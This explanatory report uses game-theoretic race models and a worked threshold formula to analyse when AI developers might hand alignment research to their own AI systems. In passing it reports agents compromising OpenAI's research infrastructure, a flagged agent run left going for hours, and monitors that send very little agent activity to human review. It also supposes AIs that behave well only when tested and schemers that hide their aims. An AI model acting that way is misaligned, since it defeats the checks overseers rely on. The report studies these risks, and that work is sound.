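# Using race models to decide when to hand alignment research to AI

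## What handing off means and why rivals affect its timing

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Companies building the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now give a growing share of it to the systems themselves, and at some point each company will have to decide whether to hand over the rest. In a *handoff*, a developer lets its AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors, and make the strategic decisions too, without humans checking each step. Redwood Research's essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this deferring to AI and includes handling outside dangers among the AI's new duties.

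A developer can use AI heavily without handing off. An agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) may write the code for an experiment, run it and draft the analysis, while a researcher picks the question and reads the result before anything depends on it. If the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals nobody intended, the researcher has a chance to notice. After a handoff that chance is mostly gone, because the AI picks the questions, judges its own results and trains the next system. The developer's safety then depends on the AI being trustworthy. A handoff can also be partial, with the developer handing off one kind of task and still checking another.

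The *handoff date* is how long a developer waits to hand off after its AI first becomes capable enough. Waiting gives the developer time to test the AI and fix the problems it finds. This lowers the *residual misalignment risk*, the probability at handoff that the AI is misaligned badly enough for the handoff to end in catastrophe. A misaligned AI is more dangerous than one bad employee because it builds its successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation is more capable than the one that built it and inherits its faults. Small faults can also add up over generations. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) calculates that an alignment method that works 99.9 percent of the time would be about 95 percent reliable after 50 generations and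 about 61 percent reliable after 500.

Waiting to hand off is also risky. A rival may overtake the developer, perhaps with an AI that nobody checked. Another danger, such as a terrorist attack with AI-designed weapons, may also arrive before the developer has AI able to deal with it. Without rivals or outside dangers, a developer could keep checking its AI for as long as checking helped.

Company leaders describe their own position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who present an economic model of such races in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to mean that each firm would slow down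 only if the others did. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that a month later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going.

### How far handoff has gone

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" more broadly, for the gradual delegation of all AI research and development, including the work that makes systems more capable. They call it complete when agents develop their successors with no human taking part. They divide it into executing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions.

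Execution is the furthest along. By November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from the 3.1 that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives for mid-August.

Review is also moving to AI quickly. Automated monitors read the agents' activity and pass a small part of it to people. According to Pistillo and colleagues, less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. For Anthropic, they put the share at 0.0001 percent at most. Monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million, and people read about 50. Because this figure leaves out engineers who check their own agents' output, it is a better measure of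 the chance that a person would catch an agent hiding something from its user than of supervision in general. An agent may also keep running after a monitor flags it. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Pistillo and colleagues count such delays as temporary, unintentional handoffs.

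Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. In an early sign of change, agents in one Anthropic project designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has the figure that best shows how quickly AI's role in research is growing. Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent by August. "Led" refers to the fifth of six levels on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, an agent completes most of a task from a general request while humans supervise, correct its course and approve the output. A handoff requires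 the sixth level, which Claude did not reach in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic got the number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It then had Claude study how staff and agents carried out the tasks, and had a separate Claude model assign the automation levels. An AI was grading how independent AI had become, and its grades may well have been off by some margin, but moderate errors would not turn 1 percent into 26 percent.

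Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect complete handoff between 2027 and 2028, but two of the sources behind those dates support something narrower. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance at 60 percent or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. This is a personal forecast about what AI will be *able* to do. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works "under human supervision". Either event could mark the start of a developer's wait before handoff, but would not determine how long that wait lasts.

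### Why the last human steps cost the most

Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand off the remaining human tasks anyway, partly because automating the last tasks speeds up research the most. Suppose a research cycle has ten steps that take people ten hours each, and an AI can do any of them in one hour. Automating the first step cuts the cycle from 100 hours to 91, so research runs about 10 percent faster. Once AI does nine of the steps, the cycle takes 19 hours, and automating the tenth cuts it to 10, which nearly doubles the speed. Each step saves the same nine hours, but from a shorter total, an effect computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. The effect already appears large in Anthropic's own data, where Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time idle, waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make them five times as fast if nothing else held them up.

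A company loses more by keeping a human in the process when it has rivals. In the ten-step example, a company that keeps its last human step runs at half the speed of a rival that has dropped it. The companies also expect that an early advantage could become a lasting lead once AI models help build their successors.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not fully support the conclusion, because something else usually slows the agents too. OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The calculation also treats a human check only as a delay. If the tenth step is where somebody would have noticed a misaligned agent, removing it doubles the speed but also removes the last safeguard, which Amdahl's law does not account for. Companies do sometimes accept a delay. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026,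 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. But when it later restricted work on its Astra model, about 85 percent of the computing power this freed went to other models.

### Race models and Nash equilibrium

Whether a company can reasonably wait depends on what its rivals do, and what they do depends on what they expect the company to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. A *race model* is a game defined by its players (here AI developers), the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets under every combination of choices.

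*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on game theory, gives an example in which two firms, NovaMind and Chronos AI, are about to release similar systems for running power grids and financial routing. Each can delay to finish its alignment work or rush ahead with known gaps. If both delay, they split the market with safe products. If both rush, both suffer from the resulting failures, but NovaMind is still better off than if it alone had delayed. The numbers below are invented to fit the story, with NovaMind's payoff first in each pair.

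| | Chronos delays | Chronos rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **NovaMind delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **NovaMind rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms rushing is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that switched to delaying would drop from 1 to 0. Each firm would get 3 if both delayed, but that is not an equilibrium because NovaMind could get 4 by switching to rushing. So the firms end up with 1 each, even though each makes the best choice it can given what the other does.

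This result depends on the payoff of 4 for rushing alone. Suppose a botched release is so dangerous that rushing alone brings only 2. Rushing together is still an equilibrium, but delaying together is now one too, because a firm that rushed while its rival delayed would get 2 instead of 3. The firms then need to trust each other to delay. Fudenberg and Koh find the same two cases in their much richer model. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops.

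### Hazard rates

The table does not include time, which matters for choosing a handoff date. The usual tool for this is the *hazard rate*, which is how likely an event is in the next stretch of time, given that it has not happened yet. For a developer that is waiting, the important one is the *rival hazard*, H, the chance per month that some rival overtakes it, given that none has so far.

If H is 5 percent, the developer has a 95 percent chance of still being ahead after one month and about a 90 percent chance (0.95 × 0.95) after two. The chance falls to about 74 percent after six months and 54 percent after twelve, so waiting a year carries about a 46 percent chance of losing the lead. Adding 5 percent twelve times would give 60 percent, which is too high because it keeps counting the risk of losing the lead after the developer has already lost it.

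The hazard can change over time. It could be near zero while rivals are far behind and rise steeply as they close in. In continuous time, with a hazard λ(t), the chance of getting to time T without the event is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the integral of λ from 0 to T. Fudenberg and Koh use this form for a different event, a disaster that wipes out every firm's profits. Their hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is.

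### What the published models let developers choose

The race models in the literature were not designed to determine when to hand off. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, one of the earliest, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two states choose how far to cut corners. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose how fast to go, and in *Racing to Ruin*, firms choose when to stop for good. Using any of these models to choose a handoff date requires reinterpreting the choice it describes as a decision about handoff, and that reinterpretation can be wrong.

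In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose when to stop, and advancing is dangerous, so a reckless firm stops late, whereas a reckless developer hands off early. If competition makes firms stop later, the matching claim is that it makes developers hand off earlier. Gan finds that, under certain assumptions, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. But a lab can race harder by buying more chips while keeping every human check, so the finding applies to handoff dates only if labs gain speed by dropping checks. The bottleneck argument gives some reason to think they would. The safety level in the racing-to-the-precipice model looks like the easiest choice to translate, since a shorter wait means less safety, but players in that model choose once, while a developer that is waiting can watch its rivals and change its mind.

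A few works come closer, but none models rival developers choosing when to hand off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) weighs an AI's misalignment against its competence to decide whether to delegate to it, but does not address when to do so. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to general AI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. That pause is close to a handoff date, but the result concerns what would be best for people alive today, not what competing developers would do.

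Qi comes closest, modeling two firms that each choose when to *release* an AI system. Longer development improves quality, quickly at first and then more slowly, and reduces the harm that a release does to society. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, between one half and all of it. A firm with no rival waits until the proportional growth rate of quality falls to the rate at which it discounts future profits. When there are two firms and both plan to release on the same date, each would gain by releasing an instant before the other. This pushes the release date earlier, until going first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and following later with a better product.

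A rival can make a firm release much earlier. In Qi's worked example, the gap between a system's quality and its ceiling shrinks exponentially. If it shrinks at a rate of 1 per year and firms discount at 10 percent a year, a lone firm releases after about 2.4 years. With a rival, the first release comes after about 0.7 years if the first mover gets 60 percent of the market, and after about 0.2 years, or ten weeks, if it gets 80 percent. Qi has both firms releasing at that early date, which does not fit the model's own payoffs, because firms that release together get only half the market each and either would do better to wait and release at 2.4 years. One early release and one late one fits the payoffs better, though the first release still comes too soon for society.

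Those dates cannot be used as handoff dates. In Qi's model, a bad release harms society but does not reduce the firm's profit, whereas a developer that hands off to a misaligned AI is itself harmed, so it has more reason to wait. But it also has more reason to hurry, because it may never get to hand off if a rival does so first, while the firm that comes second in Qi's model keeps part of the market and can take its time.

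## Calculating a handoff date when one rival may arrive first

A short calculation can account for both the harm a bad handoff would do to the developer and the chance that a rival arrives first. The example below was made for this report and uses invented numbers. It has one developer and one rival, who does not react to the developer's actions.

At the start of the wait, the residual misalignment risk is m0. Checking and repairing the AI then removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each month, the *safety learning rate* σ. After t months the risk is

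m(t) = m0 · e^(−σt)

If σ is 0.2, the first month cuts a 40 percent risk to about 33 percent. Later months remove less because less risk remains.

The rival hazard H is constant too, so the developer has a chance of e^(−Ht) of still being ahead after t months. (At 5 percent a month that is 55 percent after a year, not 54 as before, because time is now continuous.)

The outcomes also need values. A successful handoff counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. If the rival gets there first, the developer receives the *second-place value* w, which depends on what the rival does with its lead and on how much the developer minds losing. A plan to hand off at time t is then worth

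V(t) = e^(−Ht) · (1 − m(t)) + (1 − e^(−Ht)) · w

The first term is the chance of still being ahead multiplied by the chance that the handoff succeeds. The second is the chance that the rival has arrived multiplied by w. In this example, m0 = 0.4, σ = 0.2 a month, H = 0.05 a month and w = 0.3.

| Planned wait | Chance of still being ahead | Risk at handoff | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 40% | 0.60 |
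| 5.2 months | 77% | 14% | 0.73 |
| 12 months | 55% | 3.6% | 0.66 |

The middle plan is the best available. It ends in a successful handoff 66 percent of the time, a catastrophic one 11 percent of the time, and with the rival ahead 23 percent of the time. Waiting a full year cuts the chance of a catastrophic handoff to 2 percent, but it also cuts the chance of a successful one to 53 percent. The year-long plan is less safe than it looks because the rival may cause a catastrophe of its own, which w takes into account.

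### The threshold rule

To see where 5.2 months comes from, suppose the developer waits a little longer. The extra wait lowers the risk at a rate of σm per month, which raises the chance of a successful handoff by the same amount. But the rival may arrive in the meantime, at rate H. The developer would then get w instead of the 1 − m it could have had by handing off, so waiting costs H(1 − m − w) per month. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

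σm > H(1 − m − w)

Moving the terms with m to one side gives (H + σ)m > H(1 − w). The developer should therefore hand off once the risk has fallen to

m* = (1 − w)H / (H + σ)

Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the same answer. In the example, m* is 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.25, or 14 percent. At the start, waiting gains 8 percentage points a month and loses 1.5. When the risk reaches 14 percent, the gain and the loss are both 2.8 points. By the twelfth month, the gain has fallen to 0.7 points and the loss has risen to 3.3. The risk takes ln(m0/m*)/σ, or about 5.2 months, to reach the threshold. If the risk starts below the threshold, the developer should hand off immediately.

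The threshold does not depend on m0 or on how long the developer has already waited. With a constant hazard, a developer that has kept its lead for three months is in no more danger from the rival than it was on the first day. If it can measure the risk, it can hand off when the risk reaches 14 percent, whatever the date.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived a rule of this kind for an actor with no competitor. In the model, humanity faces a constant chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, and a superintelligent AI would protect it if the deployment went well. Extinction before deployment is worth nothing, so w is 0 and the threshold becomes H/(H + σ). If other causes bring a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, and deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 1 percent.

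A government or company that cares mainly about its own survival has threats to fear besides human extinction, so its H is higher. If H is 1 percent a year, the threshold would be about 9 percent. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity, if it makes deployment safe enough for a selfish actor to go ahead but not safe enough for everyone else.

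The two-developer calculation can also include outside dangers. Suppose each month carries an additional 0.5 percent chance of some other catastrophe that a successful handoff would prevent. The threshold rises to 16 percent, and the handoff date moves earlier, to 4.7 months.

At the other extreme, the rival may be about to act. As H grows relative to σ, the threshold rises toward 1 − w, the level at which handing off is exactly as good as coming second. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines a similar case in which two states are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work). Each state compares deploying now with letting the other deploy now, at the same level of safety. A catastrophe would hit both states whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the prize and the cost of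 the investment. Tan concludes that making the possible catastrophe worse would not deter either state.

The same cancellation appears here if the second-placed developer gets a share s of a good outcome and nothing in a catastrophe. Then w equals (1 − m)s, which is never more than 1 − m, however large m is. But this argument holds only if the rival would act at the same moment and no more safely. When the hazard is 5 percent a month, the rival probably will not arrive next month, so the developer is mostly comparing its own risk today with its lower risk later, and these do not cancel.

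### When waiting cannot remove the risk

Checking may stop helping before the risk is gone. An AI that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, could pass any number of tests. Let f be a floor below which waiting cannot push the risk, so that only the part above the floor shrinks:

m(t) = f + (m0 − f) · e^(−σt)

Waiting now reduces the risk at a rate of σ(m − f) instead of σm. Repeating the earlier steps gives a new threshold:

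m* = (H(1 − w) + σf) / (H + σ)

With a floor of 10 percent and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold rises from 14 to 22 percent and the handoff date moves from 5.2 to 4.6 months. The developer hands off earlier and at higher risk because the later months of checking achieve less than before. The value of the best plan drops from 0.73 to 0.68.

The new threshold is a weighted average of 1 − w and f, with weights H and σ. If the floor f is greater than 1 − w, the threshold is below the floor and the risk never reaches it. The developer should then never hand off, because even its safest possible handoff is worth less than being overtaken. In the example, this would require a floor above 70 percent, but if w were 0.9, a floor of 11 percent would be enough.

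This condition fails if the rival hands off to an AI with the same floor, because the rival then succeeds at most 1 − f of the time and w cannot exceed 1 − f. Never handing off makes sense only if the rival can become safer than the developer ever could, or can win without handing off. A developer that invokes this condition should be able to explain what the rival would do better.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a similar corner case, in which never launching is best because the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it. The alternative to launching in that paper is ordinary human life, with its usual mortality, so the case does not depend on a safer competitor.

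### Which errors move the date most

All four inputs are guesses. The next table shows how the date changes when one of them is half or twice its baseline value. The acceptable risk is in brackets.

| Input | Baseline | Half as large | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk, m0 | 0.4 | 1.8 months (14%) | 8.7 months (14%) |
| Rival hazard, H | 0.05 | 8.2 months (7.8%) | 2.7 months (23%) |
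| Second-place value, w | 0.3 | 4.3 months (17%) | 8.0 months (8%) |
| Safety learning rate, σ | 0.2 | 5.4 months (23%) | 4.1 months (7.8%) |

The initial risk matters most, moving the date by about three and a half months in either direction. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than a factor of two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) collects several. A worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI development continues at full speed. The forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. None of these is an estimate of m0, and they do not all refer to the same event. If we use them as stand-ins for m0, the model recommends handing off at 8.4 months, at 2.9 months and immediately, respectively.

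Choosing the wrong date often reduces V less than this range might lead one to expect, because V changes slowly around its peak. In the baseline case, any wait between 2.7 and 8.7 months gives a V within 0.025 of the maximum. Underestimating the initial risk reduces V more than overestimating it. If the true risk is 40 percent, believing it to be 20 percent reduces V by 0.047, twice as much as believing it to be 80 percent. A developer that believed it to be 10 percent would hand off immediately, reducing V by 0.13.

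The estimate of the rival hazard could also be off by much more than a factor of two. The handoff date is 12.4 months at a hazard of 1 percent a month and under three weeks at 20 percent. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A constant hazard with an average arrival time of 12 months is about 8.3 percent a month, which gives a date of 3.3 months. This conversion is rather crude, because it includes a substantial chance that the rival overtakes the developer in the first month, when a rival a year behind could hardly do so. A lead of known length needs a different calculation.

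The safety learning rate, σ, has little effect on the date. Faster learning lowers the risk worth accepting, but the developer also reaches that level sooner, and these effects largely offset each other. With the other inputs at baseline, the longest wait is about 5.5 months, when σ is near 0.13. If σ is below 0.0375, learning is so slow that the developer should hand off immediately, at the full 40 percent risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has the same pattern in a model without rivals, where delays are longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

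σ does change how dangerous the handoff is. Suppose a developer commits in advance to the 14 percent threshold and then learns at half the expected speed. It will reach 14 percent after 10.5 months. If it recalculated, it would hand off after 5.4 months, at a risk of 23 percent. When a rival may arrive first, the rule implies accepting more risk in response to disappointing safety work, which may seem perverse. Keeping to 14 percent would lower the developer's payoff by only 0.025. A developer that doubts its estimate of H, or doubts that it should count only its own payoff, might reasonably accept that loss.

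### Whether waiting is enough to learn

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the paper works backward from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict outside safety assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats those assessments as a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period and calculates how fast safety knowledge would have to grow to produce that improvement. By this calculation, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger when a company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. A company that devoted all of its computing power to safety would use 20 times as much but learn only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

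These rates apply to the hazard of catastrophe, which falls proportionally faster than a large probability does. Starting from a 40 percent probability, they average about 7 percent a month over the first five months with the ordinary safety budget and 20 percent with the maximum one. The baseline σ of 0.2 therefore describes a developer that puts everything it has into safety. At 7 percent, the developer would hand off after 4.5 months with a 29 percent risk, and the best plan would be worth 0.63, barely more than the 0.60 from handing off immediately. The fit relies on a rough translation of one group's judgment, but it suggests that a developer with an ordinary safety budget gains little by waiting.

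A more basic problem is that the formula for m(t) makes safety depend only on time. Tan uses the same exponential form and says that it "assumes waiting is directly related to learning". The AI in that model starts out almost certainly misaligned. With m0 at 1, the baseline date would be 9.8 months. In practice, testing one model for months may stop revealing anything new. A stronger model could do better safety research, but it could also have faults that its predecessor never showed.

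If so, the developer might do better to let its AI advance first and pause later. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause during an 18-month period of rapid progress. When safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons still apply later, the best time to pause is at the very beginning, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The beginning is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best start moves to the ninth month only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies by the end. Even then, pausing late leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. On these numbers, pausing with the first capable AI is the best choice or close to it, though the figures for productivity and for how much early research stops applying are assumptions too.

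Handing off to a stronger AI may also be more dangerous. Redwood Research recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be schemers, AIs that hide their real aims while pursuing them. If the AI keeps getting stronger during the wait, part of the safety work only offsets the new risk. If checking removes 20 percent of the risk a month and growing capability adds 10 percent, the net σ is 0.1. If capability adds more risk than checking removes, σ is negative and waiting increases the risk.

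### Researchers racing to publish

Economists have studied a similar choice in science. A researcher with a new idea can publish now and be sure of the credit, or develop the idea further and risk losing the credit. Charles Darwin had been preparing a full account of natural selection when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with much the same theory in 1858, so Darwin settled for publishing a sketch.

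Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti model such priority races in *Researcher's Dilemma* (2017). Two researchers have breakthroughs at random times, and neither knows whether the other has had one. Each decides how long to let the idea mature before disclosing it. The payoff from disclosing first grows as the idea matures, up to a point, and the researcher who discloses second gets nothing. The best time to publish is when the payoff's proportional growth rate has fallen to the other researcher's chance of publishing per unit of time. Secrecy makes waiting possible. If both researchers knew that they had made their breakthroughs at the same moment, competition would eliminate the delay.

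In the simplest version, which Bobtcheff and colleagues take from earlier work by Hopenhayn and Squintani, breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate and every researcher waits for the same length of time. Rivals then also publish at a constant rate, so a constant H can result from a rival making the best choice for itself and need not be an arbitrary assumption. The handoff rule is also a special case. If the payoff is 1 − m(t), its proportional growth rate is σm/(1 − m). Setting this equal to H gives m = H/(H + σ), which is the threshold above with w at 0. With the baseline inputs, this threshold is 20 percent and is reached after 3.5 months.

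Bobtcheff and colleagues' main result is that a race between two equally able researchers has exactly one equilibrium. Researchers develop an idea for less time before publishing when breakthroughs are more frequent, because each is more likely to lose the race, and for longer when payoffs grow faster with maturation. Making researchers better at finding ideas can therefore lower the quality of what they publish. Adding researchers has the same effect as making breakthroughs more frequent. If breakthroughs become more frequent over time and nothing else changes, later ideas get less development than earlier ones. The equivalent worry for AI is that, as capable systems become easier to build, each new developer to reach the threshold would check its system for less time than the one before.

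The second force, payoffs that grow faster, requires faster growth after every possible delay. A higher initial risk meets this requirement because it leaves more to gain from waiting at every point. A higher safety learning rate, σ, does not, because it speeds up growth at first but slows it later, once little risk remains. The result of Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore supports waiting longer with an AI that starts out more dangerous, but not waiting longer because safety research has become more productive.

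There is good evidence that scientists behave this way. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that scores each structure for quality. They estimated each project's scientific potential from what was known about the protein beforehand, and compared projects near the top of the range with those near the bottom. The high-potential projects were 60 percent more likely to end up in a race. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

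Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are simply harder to solve. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of these groups' work on important proteins should have suffered as much as other groups' did, but it suffered less. In a separate survey experiment across several fields, scientists who were told that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. In Hill and Stein's model, the runner-up keeps some of the credit, and the less it keeps, the shorter the delay, just as a lower w brings the handoff date forward.

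In structural biology, the damage from rushed work is seldom permanent. Later teams usually solve the protein again and recover most of the lost quality, at a total cost that Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A developer that hands off to a badly misaligned AI may not get a second attempt, so it has reason to check for longer than a scientist would. The calculation accounts for this by giving catastrophe a value of 0. But scientists who expect a rival skip checks they would otherwise make, and developers under similar pressure may hand off before their own estimates of the risk justify it.

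## When rivals choose too: the racing-to-the-precipice model

In the calculation above, the rival arrives at a fixed rate whatever the developer does. A real rival also has to decide how long to check its AI, and may check for less time if it expects the developer to hand off soon. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out what happens when every team competing to build the first powerful AI reasons this way.

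### How the race works

In the model, n teams race to build an AI. Each has a *capability* c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes as how quickly the team could develop the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a level of *safety* s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

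Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where the *enmity* e is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster only has to hurt all the teams equally, so it could be one that leads to a complete ban on the technology rather than the end of humanity.

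Suppose a team with capability 0.9 chooses safety 0.8, and a team with capability 0.6 chooses safety 0.4. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so the weaker team wins by taking more risk, and there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the stronger team has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If it had chosen safety 0.6, it would have won, with an expected payoff of 0.6.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The *capability spread*, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety, which can add at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, but if μ is 0.1, a little skimping is enough to decide the race.

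Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, and suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

### If nobody knows any team's capability

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety s and each wins with probability 1/n.

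Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the probability that the best rival was ahead by less than the cut. (Extra teams do not change this figure. They add rivals to overtake, but also make it more likely that another team is still in front.) Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains the team es. The cost comes in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, in which its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The team has no reason to change its safety when gain and cost are equal:

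es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the truth in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

### If each team knows only its own

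A team that knows its capability x can choose its safety level accordingly, so the equilibrium is now a function, s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that x − s(x) rises with x, since otherwise a team would do better to destroy some of its own capability. Under this assumption, the most capable team wins.

A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Cutting its safety by ε costs it ε in those races. In return, it overtakes some rivals that are slightly more capable. If s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, scores rise by only 1 − s′(x) per unit of capability, so the cut lets the team overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above it. The chance that the best rival is in that range is its width times (n − 1)x^(n−2)/μ^(n−1), and each win again gains es. Setting the gain equal to the cost and canceling what appears on both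 sides leaves

e(n − 1) · s(x) / (1 − s′(x)) = x

A straight line solves this. Substituting s(x) = kx gives ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, and therefore

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. Weak teams take the most risk because they will probably lose, and the danger of their own AI matters to them only if they win.

### If everyone knows everything

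When all capabilities are public, the race comes down to the leader and the runner-up. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with a safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake it, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, this level is 0.6. The runner-up could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would be about 0.3, the same as if it let the leader win.

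Armstrong and colleagues give a formula only for the leader, but the runner-up's safety follows from it. The runner-up has to be right behind the leader in score, because otherwise the leader could add safety and still win. Its safety must then be Δ/e − Δ, which is zero when e = 1, so a runner-up with maximum enmity stands ready to launch an AI without any precautions. (When e is below 1 there are also more dangerous equilibria, in which the runner-up threatens to launch at a safety so low that it would regret winning. The formula gives the safest one.)

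The probability of disaster is the winner's risk, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. In the table, a stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster | With n = 2, e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en | 0 |
| Their own capability | x/a | 1 − nμ/((n+1)a) if μ < a, otherwise a^n/((n+1)μ^n) | 1/3 |
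| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/((n+1)e), plus (μ−e)^(n+1)/((n+1)eμ^n) if μ > e | 5/12 |

In the numerical example, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of μ/(en) = 1, which is complete safety. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety level equal to half that capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and disaster follows a third of the time. When all capabilities are public, the capability gap between the top two teams is greater than 1 in a quarter of races, and the leader can be completely safe. In the other three quarters the risk of disaster averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12.

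### Why knowing more raises the risk

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of being the stronger one. If it cuts safety, half the time it risks a race it would have won anyway, which discourages it from cutting. Learning more removes this restraint from some teams, and which teams those are depends on what they learn. Two races with the same e and μ illustrate this.

| Capabilities | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
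|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all races | 0% | 33% | 42% |

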